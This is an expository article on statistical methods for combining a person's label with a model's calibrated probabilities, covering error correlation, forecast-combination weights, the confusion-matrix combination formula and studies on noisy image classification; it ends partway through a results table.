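# Combining correlated human and model predictions into a single decision

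## Two imperfect judges and how shared errors limit their combination

Combining human and model predictions means using a formula to turn two judgements of the same case, one from a person and one from a statistical model, into a single answer. The case may be a photograph to label, a patient to diagnose, or an event to forecast. The hope is that the person and the model will each be right on some of the cases the other gets wrong, so the gain depends on how accurate they are and how often they err on the same cases. Statisticians worked out much of the mathematics for pairs of forecasts and panels of experts, decades before today's image classifiers and language models existed.

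### One case, one label, one list of probabilities

In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021), a person looks at a case and names one of K possible labels, without stating their confidence. The model outputs a vector of K probabilities, one per label, that add up to one. A combination rule is a fixed or learned formula that takes the person's label and the model's vector and returns one prediction. In one of the paper's examples, the true label of a picture was "bear". The person answered "dog", while the model gave "bear" a probability of 0.86, which a correction lowered to 0.78. Combining this with the person's wrong label lowered the probability to 0.74, but the rule still returned "bear".

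The correction concerns calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the cases to which a calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% turn out true. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this with a single parameter, the temperature T, by dividing the model's raw scores by T before converting them into probabilities. With only two labels, this amounts to raising the odds to the power 1/T. A model that gives 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1; at T = 2 the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability 0.75. Temperatures above one make the probabilities less extreme and temperatures below one make them more extreme, but the ranking of the labels doesn't change, so the model's own accuracy stays the same. The correction can still change the combined decision, because the combination rule weighs the model's probability against the person's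 label, and an overconfident model will override the person too often.

The rule also needs an estimate of how informative the person's label is. A confusion matrix provides this by recording how often a judge gives each label when each label is the true one. If a person often mistakes cats for dogs but almost never mistakes trucks for dogs, the answer "dog" is weak evidence against a cat and strong evidence against a truck. The number of entries in the matrix is the square of the number of labels, so sixteen labels need 256 entries.

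Many combination rules assume conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, the human's label carries no further information about the model's output. Two good judges will still agree often under this assumption because both are often right, but their mistakes must be unrelated. If a picture shows a bear, for example, the model must be no more likely to fail when the person says "dog" than when the person says "bear". Badly blurred photographs can violate this assumption because they are hard for both judges.

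The bear example blends the two judgements. Another way to combine is routing, which means choosing, case by case, whether the human's or the model's answer stands. The natural ceiling for routing is oracle accuracy, the accuracy of an imaginary router that picks the right answer whenever either judge has it. No real router reaches this ceiling except by luck, since it would have to know who is right. (With more than two labels a blending rule can in principle go above it. A label that the model ranked second, and that the person did not name, may come out on top once the person's usual confusions enter the calculation.)

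Complementarity means that the combination does better than some benchmark, but researchers use different benchmarks. Kerrigan and colleagues ask whether the combination is more accurate than the human alone and the model alone. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) require a human and a machine together to beat both two humans and two machines. A mixed pair can be better than either of its members and still lose to two people, because a second person also brings new information. The comparison between pairs is relevant to someone deciding whether to buy a model or hire another reader of X-rays, while someone who already has one person and one model needs to know whether the combination beats the better of the two.

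### Why a vote between two judges gains nothing

If each judge outputs only a label, a weighted vote returns the shared label when the two agree and the label of the judge with the larger weight when they disagree. Because the weights are fixed, that is always the same judge, so the vote reproduces that judge's answers. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that a weighted majority vote of two predictors can therefore never be more accurate than its components. Settling disagreements by coin toss does no better, because the resulting accuracy is halfway between those of the two judges. A vote among three judges can be more accurate than the best of them, because two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one that is wrong.

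To improve on the better judge, a two-judge rule needs information about which judge is more likely to be right on a given case. It may use the type of case, if the person is good at cats and the model at trucks, but more often it uses confidence. For example, a person might be right 80% of the time on every kind of case. A calibrated model might also be right 80% of the time overall, but be confident and right 95% of the time on half the cases, and unsure and right 65% of the time on the other half. A rule that follows the model when it is confident and the person otherwise will be right on 87.5% of cases, compared with 80% for either judge alone.

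Human confidence can also help settle disagreements between two judges. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people labelled noisy images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Combining two people's labels was more accurate than using one person's, because when they disagreed, the statistical model could assign a higher probability to the more confident person's label.

The 7.5-point gain in the example above depends on the judges finding different cases hard. If the person is also right 95% of the time on the cases where the model is confident and 65% of the time on the rest, both judges still score 80%, but they are equally likely to be right whenever they disagree. The model's confidence then no longer helps the rule choose between them, and the gain disappears.

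### Counting the errors that both judges make

For answers that are simply right or wrong, one number describes how far the errors overlap. Write eH for the share of cases that the human gets wrong and eA for the share that the model gets wrong. If the errors had nothing to do with each other, both judges would be wrong on a share eH·eA of the cases. To allow for a link, score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros. This is the coefficient phi, the usual measure of error correlation for such outcomes: zero when the errors coincide no more often than chance would have it, one when they coincide completely. A column of ones and zeros with average e has standard deviation √(e(1−e)), and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Hence

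P(both wrong) = eH·eA + phi·√(eH(1−eH)·eA(1−eA))

and oracle accuracy is one minus this.

Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of cases. At phi = 0, both are wrong on 4% of cases, and oracle accuracy is 96%. Each 0.1 increase in phi lowers oracle accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, so it is 89.6% at phi = 0.4 and 84.8% at phi = 0.7. At phi = 1 it is 80%, the same as either judge alone. How close a real rule can get to the ceiling that oracle accuracy sets depends on more than phi. In the example where both judges struggled with the same half of the cases, phi is only 0.14 (if their errors are otherwise unrelated) and oracle accuracy is almost 94%, but the model's confidence doesn't help a router choose between them.

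Phi has two limitations that matter when comparing studies. It can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. If the human errs on 20% of cases and the model on 10%, they can both be wrong on at most 10% of cases, which limits phi to about 0.67. Phi also does not depend on which wrong answer each judge gave. If the picture shows a bear, two judges who both say "dog" count the same as one who says "dog" and one who says "chair". The difference is large in practice because disagreement at least warns of an error, while a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation.

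The formula also shows a tradeoff between a model's accuracy and how much its errors differ from the person's. When the person and the model each err on 20% of cases and phi = 0.4, the ceiling is 89.6%. If a new model errs on only 10% of cases but resembles the person more closely, with phi = 0.6, the ceiling rises slightly to 90.8%. But the new model scores 90% alone, so the most the person can add falls from 9.6 points to 0.8. The new pair is much less complementary, but it can get slightly more answers right, and its accuracy depends far less on a good router.

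### Two numerical estimates and their best weights

Where the answer is a number (next year's inflation, say, or a patient's blood pressure), the two judgements can be averaged with weights, and the effect of correlation can be worked out exactly. Suppose that each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Let sA and sH be the standard deviations of the model's and the human's errors, and r the correlation between those errors. Give the model's estimate the weight w and the human's 1−w. The error variance of the combination is then

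w²·sA² + (1−w)²·sH² + 2w(1−w)·r·sA·sH.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the model,

w = (sH² − r·sA·sH) / (sA² + sH² − 2r·sA·sH),

and putting this back into the variance gives the smallest value it can take:

sA²·sH²·(1−r²) / (sA² + sH² − 2r·sA·sH).

When the two judges are equally good, each with error standard deviation s, the best weights are a half each whatever the correlation r, and the smallest combined variance is s²(1+r)/2. This variance rises with r, from half of one judge's variance when the errors are independent to all of it when they are perfectly correlated.

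The results are different when one judge is more precise than the other. The table is for a model with standard deviation sA = 1 and a human with standard deviation sH = 2. For comparison, the last column gives the variance for two judges who both have standard deviation 1.

| Correlation r | Weight on model | Weight on human | Error variance | Error variance, equal judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
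| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

When the errors are independent, adding the human's estimate reduces the model's error variance by a fifth, even though the human is a poor judge. At r = 0.5, the human's estimate adds nothing, because the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. This happens, for example, when the human's estimate is the model's estimate plus random noise, so it tells us nothing beyond what the model's estimate does. Above r = 0.5, the variance of the combination falls again, and at r = 0.8 it is as low as it was with no correlation.

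The combination gives the human's estimate a negative weight. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain that highly correlated forecasts tend to miss on the same side, so the best combination may lie outside the range between them. Suppose the truth is 100, the model's estimate is 103 and the human's is 106. Any average with positive weights lies between 103 and 106. But if the human usually errs in the same direction as the model, only further, the gap of 3 between them helps show how far off the model is, and in which direction. The weights for r = 0.8 give 102. At r = 1 the human's error is always exactly twice the model's, so the weights become 2 and −1, and the combination gives 100.

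So correlation usually hurts, though not always when the judges' abilities differ, and the same holds for labels. Steyvers and colleagues prove that a higher latent correlation lowers the accuracy of a human-machine pair only while that correlation is below the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to the stronger's. Latent correlation is the correlation between the unobserved confidence scores that their statistical model assigns to the two judges, and ability is how well a judge's scores separate the true label from the others. The algebra is the same as before. If ability replaces one over the standard deviation, one over the smallest variance above becomes the square of the quantity that determines a pair's accuracy in their proof.

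It would be a mistake to rely heavily on the weights past the turning point. The weights for r = 0.8 are right only if r is 0.8. If the true correlation is 0.5, they give a variance of 1.33, a third higher than using the model alone, and they do worse than the model alone whenever the true correlation is below about 0.69. Radchenko and colleagues call the region of negative weights unstable for this reason. Small errors in estimating the correlation or the variances change the weights a great deal, especially when the judges are similar in ability and r is close to one.

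### What forecasters learned about dependent sources

*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of more than two hundred works, traces the idea behind these formulas to Laplace, who in 1818 derived a formula for combining two estimates of the same quantity. The formula requires the joint distribution of the errors, and Laplace concluded that nobody could use it without knowing the error distribution.

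The two-forecast version comes from Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on each set's past errors, and found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either set. They regarded negative weights as an anomaly, and most forecasters since have set such weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that zero is an arbitrary lower limit. When they used the data to set the limit on negative weights, their combinations of professional forecasts for the euro area beat the plain average by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

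Bayesian statisticians studied the same problem in combining expert opinions. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) models how a decision maker can merge several experts' probability distributions while allowing for dependence between them. When the errors are normally distributed, the merged distribution is quite sensitive to the strength of that dependence. Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) expresses the loss from dependence by equating a set of dependent sources with a smaller number of independent ones. For k equally good judges whose errors all have the same correlation r, that smaller number is k/(1+(k−1)r). Two judges are equivalent to 1.33 independent judges at r = 0.5, and to only 1.11 at r = 0.8. The number can never exceed 1/r however many judges are added, so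 at r = 0.5 the limit is two independent judges.

In practice people rarely know r, and their estimate is often bad enough to undo the benefit of using it. In *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, Winkler and Clemen (1992) blamed unstable weights for much of the poor record of methods that try to account for accuracy and dependence. Plain averages keep beating weights that ought to be better, a pattern known as the "forecast combination puzzle". Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, offer a convincing explanation for one setting, American professional forecasts of real GDP. Even after they removed an estimate of the shocks that nobody could have foreseen, the forecasters' errors were positively correlated in every pair, mostly strongly, and had similar variances. The best weights for such forecasters are close to equal, so there is little to gain from estimating them.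 When Elliott and Liao tested 6,648 groups of three forecasters on new data, the plain average won about half the time.

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) explain such high correlations in *Forecast combinations*. Errors cancel best when forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth, but this rarely happens because forecasters mostly use overlapping information and similar methods. A person and a neural network differ more than two economists do, and measurements on noisy images support this. They may also differ much more in ability, in which case the plain average is a poor choice. For the judges in the table, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the average has an error variance of 1.25 even when their errors are independent, which is worse than the model's variance of 1.

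A middle course is to estimate each judge's accuracy but treat their errors as independent. Clemen cites a 1984 simulation by Bunn and Topping in which this improved the forecasts when there were fewer than thirty past observations, the correlation was positive and the variances were roughly equal. The last condition matters because, for the unequal pair in the table, the independence weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combination does worse than the model alone once the true correlation exceeds 0.31.

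## Combining a human label with calibrated model probabilities: the confusion-matrix method

Estimating how accurate the person and the model each are, while treating their errors as independent, also gives a simple rule for combining their judgments into a label. Kerrigan and colleagues propose a rule that needs only a confusion matrix for the person and a temperature for the model. On two sets of images, it made fewer errors than either the person or the model alone.

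### From Bayes' rule to the formula

Suppose the person answers i and the model outputs the vector m. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the true label is j, up to a constant that is the same for every j:

P(j | i, m) ∝ P(i | j, m) · P(j | m).

The last factor is the probability of j given the model's output alone, for which the rule uses mj, the model's probability for j after temperature scaling. The other factor is the probability that the person answers i when the truth is j and the model has produced this particular vector. This is harder to obtain because estimating it would take a joint model of the person's answers and the model's outputs.

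Conditional independence removes this difficulty, because P(i | j, m) then reduces to P(i | j), an entry in the person's confusion matrix. Write c(i|j) for this entry, the chance that the person answers i when the truth is j. Dividing by the sum over all K labels gives the combination formula:

P(j | i, m) = c(i|j)·mj / [c(i|1)·m1 + c(i|2)·m2 + … + c(i|K)·mK].

The rule multiplies the model's calibrated probability for each label by the probability that this person would give this answer if that label were true, then rescales the products to sum to one. The label with the largest product becomes the joint answer. The rule accounts for how common each label is only through the model's probabilities, so these need adjusting first if bears are much rarer where the system is used than in the images that the temperature was fitted on.

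### When the model overrides the person

A person chooses between two labels, A and B, and is right 90% of the time whichever label is true. The person answers B, while the model gives A a calibrated probability of 0.78. Multiplying each label's model probability by the chance that the person would answer B if that label were true gives 0.10 × 0.78 = 0.078 for A and 0.90 × 0.22 = 0.198 for B. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.28, so the combined decision is B. If the model gives A 0.95 instead, the products are 0.095 and 0.045, and the decision is A, with a probability of 0.68. The decision switches to A when the model's probability for A exceeds 0.90, the person's accuracy.

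When there are more labels, the model can override the human label with less confidence. In the picture of the bear, a probability of 0.78 was enough to override the answer "dog", because the other 0.22 was spread over the fifteen other labels. For example, if people call a bear a dog 3% of the time and recognise 90% of dogs, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.01, the products are 0.78 × 0.03 = 0.023 for "bear" and 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 for "dog".

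Kerrigan and colleagues generalise the tipping point using confidence ratios. The model's ratio is m/(1−m), where m is its calibrated probability for the true label. The person's ratio is c/(1−c), where c is the probability, given the true label, that the person would give the answer they gave. This ratio comes entirely from the confusion matrix. According to their first theorem, the accuracy of the combination is at least the probability that the model's ratio exceeds one divided by the person's ratio. With two labels, the accuracy equals that probability.

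In the example, when the person is wrong, their label has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. The combination is then right only if the model's ratio exceeds 9, which means the model gives the truth a probability above 0.90. When the person is right, the label's ratio is 9, and the combination is right as long as the model gives the truth a probability above 0.10.

This makes it possible to calculate a team's accuracy. Suppose the earlier model, which is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 65% on the other half, with confidence that matches its accuracy, is paired with the person who is right 90% of the time. On the confident half, the combination always follows the model and is right 95% of the time. On the other half, the model's confidence never reaches 0.90, so the combination follows the person and is right 90% of the time. The team's overall accuracy is 92.5%, 2.5 points higher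 than the person's, even though the model alone is right only 80% of the time.

Changing the model's temperature changes its confidence but not its answers. At T = 2, its 0.95 confidence falls to 0.81, so it never overrides the person, and the team scores 90%. At T = 0.25, even its 0.65 confidence rises to 0.92, so it always overrides the person, and the team scores 80%.

Kerrigan and colleagues ran this experiment on real image classifiers. They varied one network's temperature and combined each version with the same human labels. At high temperatures the combined error rate approached the person's, and at low temperatures it approached the network's. The temperature they had fitted for calibration gave a lower error rate than either extreme.

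The theorem needs a condition that the paper doesn't state. For any answer the person gives, the probabilities of that answer under two different true labels must add up to no more than one. Someone who says "dog" 99% of the time, whatever the picture shows, violates this. When that person says "dog", the combined prediction should be correct, according to the theorem, whenever the model gives the true label a probability above 1%. But the answer carries no information, so the combined prediction is the same as the model's and is wrong whenever the model is. The condition holds in the two-label example, where the person is equally accurate on both labels, and it should hold at least roughly for people who are accurate on every label. An intermediate step of the proof compares the true label only with its strongest rival, and that version of the result is valid without the condition.

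### Fitting the matrix and the temperature

Fitting the rule requires cases with the person's label, the model's probabilities and the true label. The obvious estimate of c(i|j) is the share of cases with true label j that the person labeled i. This estimate is poor when data are scarce, because most types of mistake are rare.

Kerrigan and colleagues therefore start from a prior, a distribution that describes their beliefs before seeing the data. They use a Dirichlet distribution for each true label, which works like adding imaginary cases to the count. For example, if the prior is worth ten imaginary bears, nine of them labelled correctly, and the person then labels three of five real bears correctly, the estimate is 12/15, or 80%, instead of 60%. They set the prior by assuming that the person is equally accurate on every label, and as accurate as the model was on its training images. This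 guess requires no human labels, but it probably tends to be too high, since networks usually do better on their training images than on new ones.

The temperature T also has a prior. It is placed on log T because doubling and halving T are equally large steps on a logarithmic scale. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0.5, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1.65 and reflects the belief that neural networks are overconfident. For both the matrix and the temperature, the method uses the single most probable values given the prior and the data.

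A second theorem bounds the error caused by estimating these quantities badly. On average, the estimated product for the true label, before rescaling, differs from the correct one by no more than the sum of the absolute errors in the confusion matrix plus the model's remaining calibration error. With sixteen labels the matrix has 256 entries, and if each is off by 0.01, the first term is 2.56, which is useless as a bound on a difference that can't exceed one. Kerrigan and colleagues note that this term is K times smaller when all K labels are equally common, which brings it down to 0.16. Enough data will make the matrix as precise as needed but may not remove the calibration error, because a single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration. The theorem also assumes conditional independence, so it doesn't cover the error that comes from shared mistakes.

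The true labels are often unknown. A variant of the method handles this with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that repeats two steps until its estimates settle. It first applies the combination formula with the current matrix and temperature to get each case's probability for every label. It then re-estimates the matrix and temperature, using these probabilities as fractional counts, so that a picture with a 70% chance of being a bear counts as 0.7 bears. The algorithm learns largely from agreement between the human and the model, so if both label a bear as a dog, it will tend to treat that label as correct.

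### Earlier methods for unreliable judges

The idea of estimating judges' error rates without knowing the true answers comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated individual observers' error rates from patient records using expectation-maximisation, which they described as slow but sure. Their model gives every judge a confusion matrix. Kerrigan and colleagues keep the matrix for the person but replace the classifier's with a temperature, so that the combined decision uses the model's confidence on each picture.

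Kim and Ghahramani (2012), in *Bayesian Classifier Combination*, started from the same model, put priors on its parameters and dropped the requirement that the judges err independently. Ghahramani and Kim (2003), in an earlier report with the same title, explained that if several poor classifiers make highly correlated mistakes and one good classifier disagrees, a rule that assumes independence will lean towards the majority. They tried to fix this by letting some cases be harder than others for all judges, by modelling the correlation between each pair of judges, and by doing both.

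Their results were mixed. When four different classifiers labeled satellite images, majority voting had an error rate of 14.6%, the independent version 12.4% and the version with pairwise correlations 13.0%. Modeling the correlations helped slightly on handwritten digits and hurt on DNA sequences, where Ghahramani and Kim suspected there were too few data to learn them. All the judges in these tests were machines that output only labels.

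An even simpler rule, averaging the human and model scores, can work. Wright, Lintott and colleagues (2017) used it in *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* to look for supernovae in images from the Pan-STARRS1 telescope. At least seven volunteers judged whether each candidate was real or an artefact, and the human score was the share who called it real. A neural network also scored each candidate between zero and one. With the threshold set to let through 10% of artefacts, the volunteers missed 45.6% of the real detections, the network missed 46.7%, and the average missed 23.8%.

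The scores were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations of 0.237 in the first batch of data and 0.122 in the second, which helps explain the large gain. The comparison somewhat understates the network's performance, because volunteers normally saw only candidates that the network had scored above 0.436, which left out the artefacts it had easily rejected. For one week the astronomers lowered this threshold to 0.3, and the volunteers unanimously identified a supernova that the network had scored at 0.39.

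Wright and colleagues also tried weighting each volunteer by a confusion matrix that tracked their past answers. This reduced the share of real detections that the volunteers missed from 45.6% to 31.2%. The weighting helped much less when the volunteers' score was averaged with the network's, reducing the missed share from 23.8% to 20.5%.

### Results on two sets of images

Kerrigan and colleagues tested their formula on two existing sets of human labels collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, each labelled by about fifty people. ImageNet-16H contains photographs in sixteen categories with four levels of added noise. The models were image classifiers commonly used in 2021 and based on mid-2010s designs, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems.

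The networks had not been trained on any of the test images. The researchers fitted the matrix and the temperature on 70% of these images, evaluated the method on the other 30%, and averaged the results over random splits. On CIFAR-10H, the person was wrong on 4.62% of images, a network called ResNet-164 on 6.10%, and the combination on 2.85%. On ImageNet-16H at the lowest noise level, the person was wrong on 9.99%, a network called VGG-19 on 11.1%, and the combination on 6.62%. In both cases, adding the network's predictions cut the person's error rate by more than a third, even though the network alone was less accurate than the person.

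The more detailed results below cover stronger and weaker networks and two simpler combinations. They are error rates in per cent, averaged over 25 random splits, and differ slightly from the headline figures.

| Images and network | Person | Network | Labels only | Formula, uncalibrated | Formula, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.62 | 11.28 | 4.70 | 4.40 | 3.83 |
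| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.62 | 6.10 | 4.71 | 3.05 | 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.62 | 3.25 | 3.39 | 2.22 | 2.01 |
| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, lowest noise | 9.99 | 11.10 | 6.78 | 7.52 | 6.03 |
| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, highest noise | 39.76 | 22.07 | 21.89 | 19.45 | 19.63 |

ResNet-110 made more than twice as many errors as the person, but combining its predictions with the person's labels still improved the result. At the highest noise level, however, the combination removed only about a ninth of the network's errors, and calibration made no clear difference.

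The "person" in these tests is a composite, because the researchers drew one human label at random for each image. To check whether this mattered, they fitted a separate confusion matrix to each CIFAR-10H worker, using 25 of that worker's images and testing on the other 175 or so. With ResNet-164, the average error rate was 5.11% for the workers, 6.09% for the network and 2.87% for the combinations, similar to the results with the composite person.

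The labels-only method discards the network's probabilities and uses a confusion matrix for the network, as it does for the person. On CIFAR-10H it mostly failed to improve on the more accurate of the two, which shows that much of the gain there came from the network's confidence on individual images. On ImageNet-16H it helped at low noise, but it needed many labelled examples.

Two other alternatives differ mainly in how many parameters they learn. For ten categories, the confusion-matrix formula has 101 parameters (100 matrix entries and a temperature). A version that describes the person by a single overall accuracy has only two parameters. It learns quickly, but its eventual error rate is often higher because it ignores which categories people confuse. Multinomial logistic regression, which learns a weight for every model probability and every possible human answer, has 120 parameters.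 It did worse than the formula on CIFAR-10H and better on ImageNet-16H, though only after several hundred labelled examples. It may have done better there because it fits the weights for the human and the model jointly, so it can give less weight to evidence they share.

With only ten labelled images, the formula outperformed both the person and the network. Ten images cannot fill a matrix of a hundred entries, so at this stage the matrix consists almost entirely of the prior. The result shows that a rough guess about the person's accuracy is good enough to start with. The variant without true labels needed more human labels before it outperformed both.

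Ten examples also gave most of the improvement in calibration. The usual measure groups cases by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For ResNet-110, this gap was 5.2 percentage points without calibration, 3.0 after ten examples and still 3.0 after 5,000. The combination was better calibrated than the network, with a gap of 1.3 points after ten examples.

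The noisiest images were an exception. With about 5,000 examples, the gap was 7.3 points for VGG-19 and 8.5 for its combination with the person. Shared errors could explain this, because a rule that assumes independence will be too confident when two judges agree on a wrong label. Applying temperature scaling again, to the output of the combination, reduced the 8.5-point gap to 4.5.

Later researchers extended the formula to several people by multiplying in one confusion-matrix entry for each person. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the cost of asking them. It uses the model's output to predict what each person would say, then consults only those whose answers seem worth the cost. It was about as accurate as a method that sees everyone's labels before choosing among them, at a much lower cost. But the people in these experiments were simulated, and each gave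 the right label with a fixed probability however hard the picture was, so their errors were independent of the model's.

### How independent the judges were

If the human and the model rely on the same evidence, the formula counts it twice. Kerrigan and colleagues say that conditional independence is unlikely to hold exactly, and they list their reliance on it as a possible limitation. They point out that such a rule can still pick the best label when the assumption is false, because the probabilities can be wrong but still rank the labels correctly. They left the dependence out because modelling it would have required further assumptions and parameters. Steyvers and colleagues did model it, for noisy images. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) examine what the calibration of the human and of the model implies for the team under combination rules of this kind.

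The two image collections came fairly close to meeting the independence assumption. Kerrigan and colleagues measured how much the network's label reveals about the person's label once the true label is known, which would be zero under independence. On CIFAR-10H it was between 0.03 and 0.04 bits. On ImageNet-16H it was about 0.12 bits at the lowest noise level and rose to 0.31 for VGG-19 and 0.36 for a second network, GoogLeNet, at the highest. For comparison, VGG-19's labels and the person's share about 1.5 bits at that highest noise level when the true label is not held fixed. Such estimates tend to be too high when there are many different mistakes and few examples of each, so part of the rise may be an artefact.

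Kerrigan and colleagues also replaced the person with a second network, using only its labels and not its probabilities. Combining the two networks often failed to improve on the better one. The researchers suspect that the networks' predictions were too similar.

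## Measuring the correlation between human and machine classifiers on noisy images

Kerrigan, Smyth, Steyvers and Heliodoro Tejeda also built a statistical model that estimates how similar two judges are, whether people or networks. They used it on the noisy photographs of ImageNet-16H to compare pairs of one person and one network with pairs of people and pairs of networks.

### Two scores for every label

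In the model, each judge, human or machine, scores every possible label of a picture, and a higher score means stronger support. With sixteen labels, a person and a network have sixteen pairs of scores per picture, one for each label. Each pair comes from a bivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for two quantities at once. The average scores for the true label are aH for the human and aM for the machine, and for every wrong label they are bH and bM. The standard deviations σH and σM and the correlation ρHM are the same for all labels.

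The gap between a and b, relative to the standard deviation, determines how well a judge separates the true label from the others. The latent correlation ρHM measures how the two judges' scores deviate together from their averages. If it is positive, a picture of a bear that gets an unusually high "dog" score from the person will tend to get one from the network too. The averages already account for the true label, so a correlation of zero corresponds to the conditional independence that the confusion-matrix formula assumes.

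The network outputs a probability for every label, while the person gives only one label and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. In the model, the person has a score for every label and picks a label at random, favouring those with high scores. One parameter sets how noisy the choice is. The confidence rating depends on which of three ranges the chosen label's score falls into, with some randomness near the boundaries. These steps apply to both judges in a pair of people and to neither in a pair of networks.

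Steyvers and colleagues estimate all the unknowns together, including the parameters, the correlation and the true labels of the test pictures. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws many sets of values in proportion to how probable they are given the data. If a picture is labelled "bear" in 70% of the draws, the estimated probability that "bear" is its true label is 70%. This takes a lot of computing, which *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) criticises, along with the difficulty of extending the model. The model uses one set of parameters for everyone because the data contain few observations of each person.

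### Latent correlations for three kinds of pair

The researchers distorted 1,200 photographs at each of the four levels of noise to get 4,800 images. They had 145 participants classify 200 images each, which produced 28,997 classifications, at least six per image. The machine classifiers were AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19, each in four versions with different amounts of extra training on noisy images. At the highest noise levels, some versions of VGG-19 and DenseNet161 were more accurate than people.

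Some images were hard only for people or only for the networks. On one set of images, at most one of the six people was right, while at least four of the five networks were. On another set, all six people were right and highly confident, while at most one network was right.

At the lowest noise level, after the networks had trained for one pass through the noisy images, the latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. The estimates that involve people are less certain because one rating gives less information about the underlying scores than a full list of probabilities. But the pattern was the same when the researchers reduced each network's output to a single confidence score in a few categories, like a person's rating.

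Pairs of one person and one model were more accurate than other pairs, especially on the noisiest images. However, pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest model, was not always more accurate than pairing two people.

### How good the network has to be

Steyvers and colleagues derive a condition for when a mixed pair wins. Suppose both judges' scores have the same standard deviation σ and the average score for a wrong label is zero. Write h = aH/σ and m = aM/σ for the strength of the human's and the machine's signal. The accuracy of a pair then depends on a single quantity r:

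two people: r² = 2h² / (1 + ρHH)

two networks: r² = 2m² / (1 + ρMM)

a person and a network: r² = (h² + m² − 2·ρHM·h·m) / (1 − ρHM²)

The accuracy is the probability that the correct label's score, which is normally distributed with mean r, is higher than the scores of all the wrong labels, which have mean zero. All the scores have a standard deviation of one. A larger r always means higher accuracy, so the mixed pair is the most accurate of the three pairs when it has the largest r.

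The paper's prediction uses correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks. If each person's signal is 1, two people have r² = 2/1.62 = 1.23. The mixed pair exceeds this only if the network's signal is above about 0.79. Once the network's signal is above about 1.39, two such networks do better than the mixed pair.

These limits are easier to interpret as accuracies. With sixteen labels, a person who is right 80% of the time has a signal of about 2.7. The table gives the range of network accuracies for which a mixed pair with this person outperforms the other pairs, if the correlations within those pairs stay at 0.62 and 0.71.

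| Human–machine correlation | Network's signal relative to the person's | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 to 2.43 | 36% to over 99.9% |
| 0.33 | 0.79 to 1.39 | 64% to 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 to 1.17 | 75% to 89% |

A network outside the range can still improve on the person. For example, a network with 0.6 of this person's signal is right only 46% of the time by itself. At a correlation of 0.33, adding it to the person raises accuracy from 80% to 83%, while adding a second person raises it to 87%. Under the formula, a mixed pair is never worse than its better member, and it equals that member only when the ratio of the weaker signal to the stronger is exactly the correlation. An ideal combination is therefore almost guaranteed to be complementary in the usual sense of beating both members. The limits of the range come from comparing the mixed pair with two judges of the same kind.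 That comparison ignores cost, and a second network is usually much cheaper than a person, so a mixed pair that wins by a small margin may not be worth paying for.

As with numerical estimates, raising the human-machine correlation helps the pair once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the weaker judge's signal to the stronger's. If the person alone has an r² of 1 and the network has 0.3 of the person's signal, the pair's r² is 1.09 at a correlation of zero, 1.00 at 0.3 and 1.14 at 0.6. At the measured correlation of 0.33, a further rise helps only if one judge has more than three times the other's signal.

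The formula gives the accuracy of a combination that has access to every score from both judges. In practice, we get less information about people's scores than about networks' scores, so two people should be at a disadvantage against a mixed pair, and a mixed pair against two networks.

Across 320 comparisons, which varied the noise, the extra training and the networks, Steyvers and colleagues found that mixed pairs did best only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. They describe this range of accuracy differences as relatively narrow, but it includes networks that are worse than people as well as networks that are better. A hospital could therefore gain more from adding a model somewhat less accurate than its doctors than from adding another doctor, and people's judgements do not immediately become useless when a model overtakes them.

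### What confidence contributes

To find out which information matters, the researchers removed three parts of the combination in turn: the machine's confidence, the human's confidence and a class-specific error model, which corrects for the labels that each classifier tends to confuse. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five networks. Higher numbers in the column headings mean more noise.

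| Information used | Noise 80 | Noise 95 | Noise 110 | Noise 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5 | 85.8 | 76.9 | 63.6 |
| Labels, class-specific errors | 90.1 | 87.2 | 80.5 | 67.4 |
| Labels, human confidence | 90.3 | 87.6 | 81.5 | 68.6 |
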